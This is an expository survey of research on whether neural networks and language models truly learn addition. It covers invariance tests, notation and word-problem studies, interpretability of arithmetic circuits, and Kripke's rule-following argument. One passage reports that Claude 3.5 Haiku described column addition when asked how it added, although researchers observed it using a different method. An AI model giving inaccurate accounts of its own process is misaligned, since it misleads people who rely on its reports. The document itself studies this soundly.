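The same architecture can pass or fail depending on how the researchers write the sums. Zhou and colleagues found that without index hints, none of the methods of encoding position they tried could extend addition to longer numbers. Two did badly even on 40-digit sums, which were within the training range.

The best format also depends on the network's size. In experiments by Cho and colleagues, one-layer networks were nearly perfect on long numbers when the sums had padding and reversed answers. When no numbers were reversed, these networks made some mistakes even at the training lengths. Six-layer networks did better than one-layer networks without padding or reversal, but got slightly worse when the researchers added both. The suggested explanation is that a larger network has more capacity than the simplified task requires, and uses the excess to learn a shortcut.

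Whether a network fails on longer numbers depends on the combination of its training data, architecture and number format, and sometimes on the random seed. One failure doesn't show that neural networks in general can't extend addition to longer numbers, since several have. But the network that failed still lacks a general ability to add, at least in that format. To find out what it is missing, a tester can train the same design again with labels that mark which digits have the same place value. If the new networks consistently succeed on long numbers, the original design's main difficulty was lining up the digits rather than adding them.

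## Keeping the rule while changing notation, order or wording

How accurately a network adds can depend on how the sum is written, even though 37+58 is the same problem in every format. In an invariance test, the tester changes something that should not affect the answer, such as the order of the two numbers, and checks whether the system's answer stays the same. The test also works on language models that have already been trained, because it requires no knowledge of their training data.

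If $x$ is a problem and $g(x)$ is the changed version, a model $M$ passes when

$$M(g(x)) = M(x)$$

after the tester translates any new notation back. The equation doesn't mention the correct answer, so a system that always answers 7 would pass. Testers therefore need to look at accuracy too.

### Which changes should make no difference

Someone who can add should get 95 for every problem below, but most of the changes also create extra work:

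| Change | New version of 37+58 | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 58+37 | Almost none |
| Number words | Thirty-seven plus fifty-eight | Reading the words |
| New symbols | iy+vr, with a key | Translating every digit |
| Units | 0.37 metres plus 58 centimetres, in centimetres | Converting one length |
| Story | 37 apples and 58 more | Choosing the operation |

Failing with new symbols is weaker evidence that a system hasn't learned to add than failing when the two numbers are swapped. An adult who knows how to add, but first saw new symbols for the ten digits a minute ago, would be slow with them and would probably make mistakes in a 15-digit sum.

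Random slips can also make a learner's answers inconsistent across two versions of a problem. If the learner gets each version right with probability $p$, and its errors on the two are independent, it will get exactly one right in $2p(1-p)$ of cases. At 90% accuracy, this is 18%. A tester who finds inconsistent answers has to check whether they are more common than slips alone would produce.

### Swapping the two numbers

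In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 100,000 sums of two whole numbers, each below $2^{64}$, which has 20 digits. Every sum appeared in both orders. Twelve leading models got between 73.8% and 99.8% of the sums right in ordinary digits. The researchers then checked whether the models behaved like a learner that has the rule, which should add equally well in either order and with new symbols, and should never become more accurate as the numbers get longer. The models fell short on all three tests, and Yan and colleagues concluded that the models add by matching patterns.

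The headline result on order is that models got one order right and the other wrong in up to 20% of cases, which is roughly the average for three models with seven or eight billion parameters. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, did so in 15% of the 50,000 pairs, but it also got 17% of all sums wrong. If its errors on the two orders were unrelated, it would get A+B right and B+A wrong in about 14% of pairs (0.83 × 0.17), or 28% counting both directions. Its inconsistency is therefore no greater than you would expect from its overall error rate.

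Yan and colleagues also ran each sum ten times, with some randomness in the model's choice of tokens, and counted the pairs that a model got right all ten times in one order and wrong all ten times in the other. The three small models averaged only 52 such pairs, while Meta's much larger Llama-3.3-70B had 1,771, or 3.5%. Random slips wouldn't affect only one order every time, so for a small share of sums, order affected whether this model answered correctly.

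The evidence from length is weaker. Several models got worse at four to six digits and then better again at eight to ten, which is odd for a learner that only makes occasional slips. But this unevenness can come from the notation, because the way a model splits numbers into tokens can make its accuracy uneven, as it does for GPT-5. Barman and colleagues also point out that longer numbers test how well a model represents the numeral as well as how well it adds. Some models did not show this pattern. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from over 99% at two digits to 84% at eight and 79% at ten.

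### Letters in place of digits

One version of the test replaced the digits 0 to 9 with the letters u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c, so that 1996+126 became dcce+dae. The prompt contained a table with the sum of every pair of letters, instructions for working through the columns, and two solved examples. A model could in principle get every answer right by following the instructions, without mapping d to 1.

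Few did well:

| Model | Ordinary digits | New symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 94.9% | 14.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2% | 56.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.6% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 74.2% | 27.2% |

The paper's abstract gives the accuracy with symbols as at most 7.5%, but that is Claude's score, and several models did better. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the last model in the table are reasoning models, trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The last one is a Llama model trained further on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. It scored slightly lower than Llama-3.3-70B with ordinary digits but almost seven times as high with symbols.

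One possible explanation is that the models know the procedure but sometimes slip when carrying out its unfamiliar steps. If a typical sum has 12 columns and slips are independent, 7.5% accuracy corresponds to getting 81% of columns right, and 56% accuracy to 95%. Yan and colleagues also found that accuracy with symbols tends to fall steadily as the sums get longer, as it would if each extra column added another chance of a slip. They did not test people, so it is unclear how much less accurate these models were than a careful adult.

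The exact scores need some caution too. Qwen2.5-7B got 0.58% of all symbol sums right, but its score on sums of one to three digits is 29% in one breakdown by length and 55% in another. About a tenth of the dataset is pairs of numbers below 100, so these figures can't all describe the same test.

The training experiments are better evidence that the skill depends on the notation. When Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B further on ordinary sums, its accuracy on them rose from 83% to 97%, but its accuracy on sums written in symbols fell from 0.58% to zero. When they trained it on symbol sums instead, it reached 31% on those and got no ordinary sums right. It may have failed on the ordinary sums mostly because it wrote letters where it should have written digits. But if practice in one notation had improved a general procedure for adding, some of the improvement should have carried over to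 the other.

Yan and colleagues also report that explaining the rule made models worse. Qwen2.5-7B's score for handling carries dropped by about 29 percentage points when the prompt included a description of column addition and two worked examples. The worked examples may have caused the drop. After finding the digits of the answer, they multiply each one by its place value and add the results, which could easily introduce mistakes in a 20-digit sum. The score also depends on another language model, Phi-4, which judged whether the carries were right. Hu and colleagues had more success with rules when they trained models to restate them at every step.

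Researchers used other number bases for a similar purpose with earlier models, as Hu and colleagues did with base 9. Base 9 keeps the familiar digits but changes the answers to many sums. A model trained on ordinary sums then has to override answers it has learned well, which makes the test harder to interpret than one that only changes the symbols. The models Hu and colleagues tested date from 2023, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

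### The digits of other writing systems

Millions of people write numbers with symbols other than the digits 0 to 9. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) rewrote 336 arithmetic problems in 20 other numeral scripts, including Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and in the paper's title. The models tested included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3. Their accuracy fell by between 66% and 87% on average.

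The models could read most of these digits. When the task was only to convert a number into ordinary digits, they averaged between 77% and 92%, and Claude made no mistakes in 18 of the 20 scripts. So a model that could convert the numbers and add them often failed when it had to do both. Naming the script didn't help, but providing a key that matched each unfamiliar digit to an ordinary one helped a lot. Reddy and colleagues chose not to prompt the models to work step by step. Their results show that the models don't reliably combine the two skills unprompted, but not how well they would do with written working.

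Punctuation also caused trouble. Much of Europe writes 922,436.38 as 922.436,38. Most models handled such changes when they could answer in any format, although Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly. When the answer had to follow the format of the question, accuracy fell, but giving the models two solved examples raised it by 20% to 60%. Some of the confusion is understandable, because 4.359 on its own could mean either a little over four or more than four thousand.

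### A sum that reads like a question

Symbols can also have a misleading meaning. *Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) replaced the digits and the plus and equals signs with words. In one prompt, 34825+6071= becomes "what is the capital of France , answer in one word", where "what" means 3, "is" means 4, "France" means plus, and so on. The prompt gives the full key and asks for the result of the calculation, which is 40,896, but a model might answer "Paris" instead.

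There were five sums of three- to five-digit numbers, each in five versions, and every model tried each version of each sum ten times. The table shows how often the models gave the correct sum:

| Symbols | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless strings of letters | 94% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Unconnected words | 90% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| A statement | 82% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
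| A request for a longer text | 60% | 60% | 94% | 100% |
| A question with a one-word answer | 40% | 40% | 88% | 94% |

The paper's subtitle is "When Reasoning Models Can't Compute an Addition", but one of the two reasoning models tested, o1, was the most accurate of the four models. The other, DeepSeek-R1, was among the worst. De Leeuw and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought can reduce accuracy by repeating the misleading words, which may be true of R1 but is hard to reconcile with o1's results. GPT-4o and R1 also have identical scores in four of the five rows, which is surprising for two unrelated models.

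GPT-4o always attempted the calculation, even when the symbols formed a question, but still got most of those sums wrong. The meaning of the words must therefore have interfered with translating the digits or with adding them. People have similar trouble naming the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in blue. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because there were only five sums, so one that a model always gets wrong lowers its score by 20 percentage points. All four models had been released by early 2025.

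### New numbers in familiar word problems

Word problems allow a slightly different test, in which the numbers change but the method of solution stays the same. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 problems from GSM8K into templates and filled each one with new names and numbers 50 times. This gave them 50 sets of 100 problems. They also made a version in which each problem contains an additional clause that has no bearing on the answer. These are the results for five of the 25 models:

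| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3 mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models can't reason logically and instead imitate solution steps from their training data. Part of their evidence was that scores varied between the 50 sets. For Gemma 2 9B, the best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart. But a fair amount of variation is inevitable with 100 problems per set. If a model has a 79% chance of solving each problem, the standard deviation of its score is

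$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.79 \times 0.21} \approx 4.1$$

points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically be about 18 points apart. Some problems are harder than others, which reduces the expected spread, but a gap of 12 points is still unremarkable.

The drop from the original problems to the new ones is open to a similar objection. The score on the originals also comes from only 100 problems, so Gemma's 87% has a standard error of over 3 points. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) argued in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* that a proper test has to allow for the uncertainty in both scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues disagree with their assumptions, but acknowledge in an appendix that the drops are not statistically significant under those assumptions.

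In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the experiment with 20 of the open models, using a statistical method that accounts for some problems being harder than others. Only eight models showed a significant change. The new problems also generally contained larger numbers, and after accounting for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight. When the models wrote a short program and left the arithmetic to a computer, the size of the numbers no longer had a significant effect.

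Most of the 25 models in the original study did at least slightly worse on the new problems, and a statistically insignificant difference doesn't prove that a model did equally well on both sets. Some models may well have seen the original problems in training. But the decline was small for the strongest models of 2024, and the larger numbers in the new problems explain part of it for the weaker models. The decline is therefore poor evidence for a claim about the reasoning of language models in general.

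### Irrelevant clauses and changed conditions

Irrelevant clauses lower accuracy by much more than chance would explain. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues examined this effect most closely in Llama 3 8B and Phi-3. Those two models improved little even when given eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause.

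This mistake is partly excusable, because nearly every number in a school problem matters and a reader may assume that the five small kiwis do too. Other clauses suggest a calculation even more strongly, such as one about donating some of the loaves and muffins in a question that compares their cost. Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't test people on these problems, so we can't tell how many pupils would make the same mistake. The models added and subtracted correctly here, but they chose an operation that the story didn't call for.

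A model might also ignore a change that affects the answer. If Oliver had given five kiwis away, 185 would be right, and a model that had learned to disregard all such clauses would answer 190. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests for this kind of error with RoR-Bench, a set of elementary problems with subtly altered conditions. Yan, Xu and colleagues found that changing one phrase could lower the performance of top models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 by up to 60%, and concluded that the models were reciting solutions from their training data. A good test of word problems needs both changes that affect the answer and changes that don't, because a model could do well on just one kind by always using new details or always ignoring them.

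### Tests on models from 2026

The word-problem results above come from models at least one generation old. More recent work suggests that small open models still have some trouble with changes of notation, though far less than the older results might suggest. Atta-Duncan (2026), in *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, wrote 3,600 short word problems and rewrote their numbers without changing the quantities, for example 0.5 as 1/2, 12 as "twelve", 8230 as 8.23×10³, or 2 metres as 200 centimetres. The five systems tested were GPT-OSS-20B, Mistral Small 4 and two sizes of Qwen3.5, one of which was run at two levels of numerical precision. All ran with little or no reasoning before the answer.

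The systems solved 96.9% to 99.6% of the problems in their standard form, and solved every version of a problem in 84.8% to 98.1% of cases. Writing numbers as words made almost no difference, while using fractions lowered the Qwen models' accuracy by 6 to 8 percentage points. These are all common notations, so the results don't show how the models would do with invented letters. Changing the numbers themselves is also still a useful test. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) automates the procedure and finds that how well models handle the changes varies substantially between datasets.

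Atta-Duncan's study also includes a clear case of a low score caused by the marking rather than the model's arithmetic. The marking program accepted 1.494e4 but not 1.494×10⁴, and the prompt didn't mention this. GPT-OSS-20B scored 1.7% on problems with scientific notation, and 98.8% after Atta-Duncan corrected the marking. Without that correction, the model would have seemed able to add ordinary numbers but not when the notation changed.

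Mistral Small 4 did have difficulty with units. It got only 69.9% of those problems right, and 265 of its 301 wrong answers were off by an exact power of ten. Asked for the total length in metres of 11 boards of 330 centimetres each, it correctly calculated 3,630 centimetres but answered 3,630 metres.

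## What models compute internally when they add

Changing the notation or wording of a sum can expose a shortcut, but two systems can give the same answers on every test and still work differently. Suppose one system adds 36 and 59 by columns, while another estimates that the total is about 92 and separately works out that it ends in 5. Both answer 95, which the second system gets by choosing the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The second method works whenever the estimate is off by less than 5, so both systems could score 100% on two-digit sums. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the calculations inside neural networks to try to find out which method a network uses.

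### Reading activations and changing them

As a network processes a sum, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, that depend on the input. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to read one fact from the activations, such as whether the tens column produces a carry. If the probe succeeds on new sums, the activations contain that information. But the network may not use it, and the probe may be computing part of the answer. A typical probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so if a layer only stores 36 and 59, the probe could find the total by adding them itself.

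An intervention changes some activations while the network is running. In an ablation, researchers set them to zero or to their average value. In activation patching, they replace them with activations from another problem. For example, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) ran language models on problems such as 226−68 and replaced one part's activations at a time with those from problems such as 21+17. If a replacement makes the model less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38, the answer depends on information in that part.

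Ablation can be misleading because a network may need a part that does no arithmetic. For example, removing whatever carries the 59 to the place where the addition happens would also make the answer wrong. A patch gives stronger evidence when it produces a specific new answer that the researchers predicted, but the network may still use another method for other sums.

### How a table of answers became a rotation

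The clearest example of a network replacing memorised answers with a general method comes from modular arithmetic, which keeps only remainders. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of a table of results and tested them on the rest. Trained on half of the table for division modulo 97, a network got nearly all its training problems right within 1,000 steps. It took almost a million steps to do as well on the other half, and showed very little sign of generalising before step 100,000. This delayed generalisation, called grokking, was typical when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise. With more data, accuracy on the training and test problems rose together. On a more complicated formula, the networks never generalised, even when trained on 95% of the table.

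Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a one-layer transformer had learned from 30% of the additions modulo 113. Its method resembles adding on a clock face. To find the time 7 hours after 8 o'clock, turn the hand 240° for the 8 and another 210° for the 7. That makes 450°, a full turn plus 90°, so the hand points to 3. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of an angle and combines them using the identity

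$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

and a similar one for the sine. Here $w$ is the angle for one unit, which is 30° on a clock. For 8 and 7 the right-hand side is (−0.5)(−0.87) − (−0.87)(−0.5) = 0, which is the cosine of 90°.

The network then gives each possible answer $c$ a score based on $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is 1 for the right answer. On the clock, the right answer is 3, and its neighbours, 2 and 4, score 0.87. On a dial with 113 positions, the neighbours would score over 0.998, so a tiny error could change the answer. The network avoids this by using five angles at once, from 14/113 to 52/113 of a full turn per unit. If all five count equally, the right answer gets a total of 5 and its neighbours get about −2.

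Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by altering the network. When they removed the five frequencies that correspond to these angles, the network did no better than chance. Removing all the other frequencies instead slightly improved its performance. They also replaced 433 of the network's 512 neurons with formulas based on sines and cosines, and its accuracy didn't change.

They detected the switch from memorised answers by removing the five frequencies at different points in training and testing the network on its own training sums. A network that relies on memorised answers should hardly need those frequencies, and for the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network could fit the training sums without them. Over the next 8,000 passes, removing them did more and more damage, although the ordinary test score was still what pure memorisation would produce. The test score rose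 sharply only after that, while the network was losing its remaining memorised answers. The likely cause of the switch is weight decay, a training setting that keeps shrinking the parameters, because the rotation method needs smaller parameters than memorisation does. Without weight decay or a similar setting, the networks did not make the switch.

A network can therefore move from stored cases to a rule that covers every valid input. But this task is much easier to cover than ordinary addition, because each of the 113 numbers is a single symbol and the network never has to line up digits, carry or handle longer numbers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric solution in a network that generates images. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025)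 recounts earlier findings that different training settings lead to different mechanisms.

Researchers' findings also depend on their tools. Networks seemed to use a messier method for modular multiplication until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analysed it in a way suited to multiplication. The network turns multiplication into addition by treating numbers as powers of the same base and adding the exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5.

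### Partial rules in language models

Nikankin and colleagues found no single method of this kind in the four language models they examined (two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J). In the smaller Llama model, which they studied most closely, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to answer most problems with numbers up to 1,000. About 91% of these neurons followed a simple pattern. On 226−68, for example, one neuron is active because the answer is between 150 and 180, and others are active because the first number is even.

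Each such pattern is a heuristic, a partial rule that narrows down the answer. For example, one neuron might raise the scores of answers from 150 to 180, another those of answers ending in 8, and a third those of answers from 140 to 160. Only 158 fits all three patterns, so it gets the highest total score. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised sums.

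Removing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on problems that fitted it by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. In a sample of 100 problems, those the model got wrong had more applicable heuristics than those it got right, but their total support for the correct answer was slightly weaker, so the errors didn't come from a shortage of heuristics. In Pythia, the heuristics developed gradually and were already the main mechanism at the earliest stage of training with good accuracy, so there was no sign of a switch like the one in modular addition.

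Nikankin and colleagues point out that people chose the categories of heuristics and that the model may use different ones. The models they studied also read several digits as one token, and a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently.

Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, is more inclined to see an orderly calculation. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which got 97.3% of sums of one to six digits right, has 32 layers. Different kinds of information became readable at different depths:

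| Information | Where it became readable |
|---|---|
| Form of the expression, such as a+b or a+a | Nearly perfect by layer 14 |
| Carries and the total | Rising in the middle layers, nearly perfect by layer 19 |
| Separate digits of the total | High accuracy after about layer 28 |
| The correct answer as the most likely next token | Layers 23 to 31, most often 30 |

Unlike in column addition, the carries from the units, tens and hundreds all became readable at about the same depth, and the total became readable before its separate digits. Yan used probes and a method for reading off the model's provisional answer at each layer, but did not intervene on the model's computation. The four stages therefore show when information becomes available but not which steps produce the answer, and a collection of heuristics could produce the same sequence.

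### A rough total and an exact last digit

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two paths inside Claude 3.5 Haiku that work in parallel to add 36 and 59. One gives a rough total while the other determines the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. The last-digit path uses a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5.

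The same component is also active in text without a plus sign. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volumes are numbered yearly from 1960, the model has to predict the year 1995, which is 1959+36. When researchers replaced the component for 6+9 with the one for 9+9, the model predicted 1998 instead. Since 9+9 ends in 8, this is good evidence that the component does part of the addition.

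When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This method correctly gives 95, but the researchers observed Claude using a different one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from people's explanations, but had to develop its own methods for doing them directly. A tester therefore can't discover a model's method by asking for it. Anthropic also says that its technique for studying the computation captures only a fraction of it, even on short prompts, and that its tools may create some of the patterns it finds.

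### One adder for numbers, months and weekdays

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) argues that language models use a version of the clock method for ordinary sums. Nikankin and colleagues think these repeating patterns are only part of a more complex mechanism. The two accounts overlap, because a neuron that responds to totals ending in 2 both implements a heuristic and marks a position on a ten-hour clock.

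*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving six steps around the circle in which it represents the months. Goodfire, an AI company with researchers on the team, calls this shared mechanism an "addition module".

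The evidence comes largely from patching, which means inserting a model's activations from one prompt into another. Inserting activations from "6+8=" into an unrelated question about months should make the model answer February, because 14 wraps around to 2 in a 12-month year. Such patches worked about as often for months as the model normally answers correctly, and at least 40% of the time for weekdays and hours. When activations from questions about months were inserted into ordinary sums, the model gave the predicted total over 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large.

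Much of the computation happens in 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the others in the layer left it at 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups whose activity repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 units. For 18+4, one group indicates that the total is even and another that it ends in 2, while the groups with longer periods narrow down its size.

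The model got 82% of questions about months right when the interval was at most a year, and most of its mistakes came when the answer fell in the following year. When it wrongly answered questions such as twenty months after October, patching showed that it had still calculated the right total, here 30, in 63% of cases. A low score on calendar questions would therefore underestimate how well the model adds. However, the study covers only one model and small numbers, and it doesn't explain how the model converts totals to months.

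### The number at the end of the working

These studies concern answers that a model gives directly. With a chain of thought, the answer may also depend on steps the model has already written, but correct steps do not guarantee that it uses them. Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, tested this with three small models on GSM8K word problems they had solved. Liu altered the numbers in the working, added the marker that comes before the final answer, and let the model complete it. These are the shares of correct answers, from slightly different subsets of the problems:

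| Working before the answer | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct throughout | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |
| Wrong steps, correct final number | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| Correct steps, wrong final number | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Correct steps, no final number | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| No working | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

The models mostly copied the number at the end of the working, whether or not it followed from the steps. Qwen could finish about 40% of the problems from the earlier steps alone, but rarely did so when there was a wrong number to copy. It copied a wrong number 89% of the time when it followed "the answer is", but only 45% when the number stood alone. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were more selective about copying.

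Copying the last number is sensible when the working is one's own, and a person who had just written "so the total is 95" would do the same. Liu's interventions test only how a model gets from finished working to an answer, so the model may still have calculated each step properly when it first wrote the solution. But a correct final answer after faulty steps is poor evidence of hidden arithmetic, since the model may have copied the last number.

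### Can many heuristics amount to a concept?

If having the concept of addition means being able to add in general, the method shouldn't matter as long as it works. We wouldn't say that a child lacks the concept because she works out 7+8 as 7+7+1. Combining a close enough estimate with the correct last digit also always gives the right answer, although neither is enough alone. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) makes a similar point about the mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B, whose parallel parts are each ambiguous but together identify one answer. It argues that a mechanism this general justifies some trust in answers to new sums.

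However, the heuristics may work only in a limited range. For 36+59, an error of 5 is about 5% of the total. To get within 5 of the sum of two ten-digit numbers, an estimate would have to be accurate to roughly one part in two billion. Heuristics for small numbers don't provide a way to reach that precision, whereas column addition just requires more columns. Some models' limited lookahead and trouble with unfamiliar symbols also suggest that direct methods are fragile.

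Carries are the main gap in the evidence. According to *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), no study of addition in language models has found a component that changes an output digit and also updates the carry correctly. The paper therefore questions whether models rely on the mechanisms found so far. The experiment with the journal *Polymer* can't settle this, because 6+9 and 9+9 both produce a carry. A better test would make the model treat the 9 in 36+59 as a 0, but only in the last-digit path. If that path also controls the carry, the answer should become 86. If the model only combines the new last digit with its old estimate of 92, the answer should be 96.

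Transformers can represent carries explicitly. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small model that learned to do so for multiplication when the problems were suitably formatted. The paper suggests that the training data of large language models never required them to learn a systematic carry. A model without a systematic carry could still add long numbers by writing out its working column by column, using heuristics only within each column.

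A model that uses these heuristics may therefore still have the concept of addition. That depends on whether the heuristics are reliable enough for the small steps and whether the model can combine those steps correctly on numbers of any length. Knowing the mechanism helps testers decide where to look for failures. If a model relies on estimates, for example, a tester should try sums where a small error in the estimate would change the answer.

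## Whether a finite test can show which rule a model follows

A test can include only finitely many of the infinitely many possible sums. The philosopher Saul Kripke based a well-known argument on this limitation in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. The argument is about people rather than machines, but its main example is addition.

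### Plus and quus

Suppose that you have only ever added numbers below 57, and someone now asks you for 68+57. You answer 125. A sceptic objects that you should say 5 if you want to go on using the plus sign as you always have. According to the sceptic, you never meant plus by it. You meant quus, which Kripke defines as

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

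The sceptic agrees that 68 and 57 make 125. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* explains, the dispute is over which function your plus sign stood for. The argument has five steps:

1. Every sum you have worked out so far has the same answer under plus and under quus.
2. If you meant plus, some fact about you must make that true.
3. This fact must exclude quus, and it must also show why you ought to answer 125 now.
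4. No fact about your behaviour or your mind does both.
5. There was therefore no fact about what you meant. The same reasoning applies to the present and to all other words, so nobody means anything by any word.

The fourth step needs the most defence, and Kripke examines about ten candidate facts. One is that you learned a general method, such as counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. The sceptic replies that by "count" you may have meant "quount", which matches counting unless one of the heaps has 57 or more marbles. The sceptic can give the same reply to any further instruction that explains what you meant by "count".

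Kripke calls the conclusion "insane and intolerable", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* points out that he endorses neither the argument nor the solution he finds in Wittgenstein. He doesn't think that anyone means quus, and the puzzle is to explain what makes it false that they do.

### Why more test sums leave the same gap

The first step works just as well for a model. Let $S$ be the set of all sums in its training data and in the test. The rule

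$$f(a,b) = \begin{cases} a+b & \text{if } (a,b) \text{ is in } S \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

gets a perfect score and isn't addition. One could replace the 5 with any other number, or let the rule go wrong on just one untested sum, so infinitely many rules fit the same results.

An out-of-distribution test makes $S$ larger, but $S$ is still finite. The 100-digit tests by McLeish and colleagues excluded many rules that fail on shorter numbers, but could not exclude a rule that fails only at 150 digits. Barman and colleagues argue that, for language models in general, success on a few selected extensions only adds to the finite record and does not establish that a model has acquired the rule.

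A threshold like Kripke's 57 is less far-fetched for a machine than for a person. The position labels in Abacus Embeddings, for example, give a network a quus-like threshold that the researchers chose. Every language model also has a maximum text length and can't add numbers that don't fit within it.

A finite test can settle the matter if the tester already knows enough about the mechanism. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, prove this for idealised transformers that have no position embeddings and round every number to one of a fixed set of values. If two of them agree on every string up to a certain length $C$, they agree on all strings. Such a network has a limited number of internal states and can never return to one it has left, so any disagreement has to show up before the states run out. One of the two bounds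 on the length is

$$C = \binom{rL + |\Sigma|}{|\Sigma|}$$

where $L$ is the number of layers in the larger transformer, $|\Sigma|$ is the number of different symbols, and $r$ is a constant that depends on the precision. Take two layers and 12 symbols, for the ten digits, the plus sign and the equals sign. Even if $r$ were only 1, $C$ would be 91, and there are more than $10^{98}$ strings of that length.

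Nobody could run such a test, and the theorem doesn't cover ordinary addition. A machine with a fixed number of states can't store a number of unlimited length, so none of these transformers adds correctly at every length. Still, the theorem shows that identifying a model's rule from a finite test requires a limit on what the model could be doing, and no list of right answers provides that limit.

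For more capable models, a tester who knows a limit on the model's size may still not know how long the test strings must be. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) show in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no method can compute a sufficient length for every program in the language C-RASP. A sufficient length exists for any given program size, because there are finitely many programs of that size and any two with different behaviour differ on some string. But a method for computing that length could also be used to decide whether two programs always give the same answers. Yang and colleagues prove that no method can decide this, even for programs with only two levels of counting.

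### Meaning and prediction

Kripke's question differs from the problem of induction, which is how past observations can justify expectations about new cases. His sceptic grants you perfect memory and complete access to your own mind, and still asks what makes it true that you meant plus. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) distinguishes the argument from scepticism about what we can know, though it notes that some philosophers read it differently.

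Test designers mostly face the problem of induction. They have decided that the plus sign stands for addition, so 5 is a wrong answer to 68+57 whatever the model "meant". But they don't know how the model would answer the sums they left out. If the model has fixed parameters and chooses tokens without randomness, it gives a definite answer to each sum it can read, and they can find that answer by running it.

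Tanswell and Berg argue in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* that even an extremely reliable model can't be trusted to have settled on the same concepts as human mathematicians. This is a version of the same problem, but it is also about knowledge. The worry is less pressing for sums than for long proofs, because anyone can check a sum without knowing how the model produced it. It matters when people want to rely on answers that nobody will check.

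Kripke's question arises again when a tester interprets mistakes. If a learner answers 28 to 19+19, it may be adding and forgetting the carry, or it may be correctly following a rule that has no carries. Calling the answer a slip assumes that the learner was following the rule for addition.

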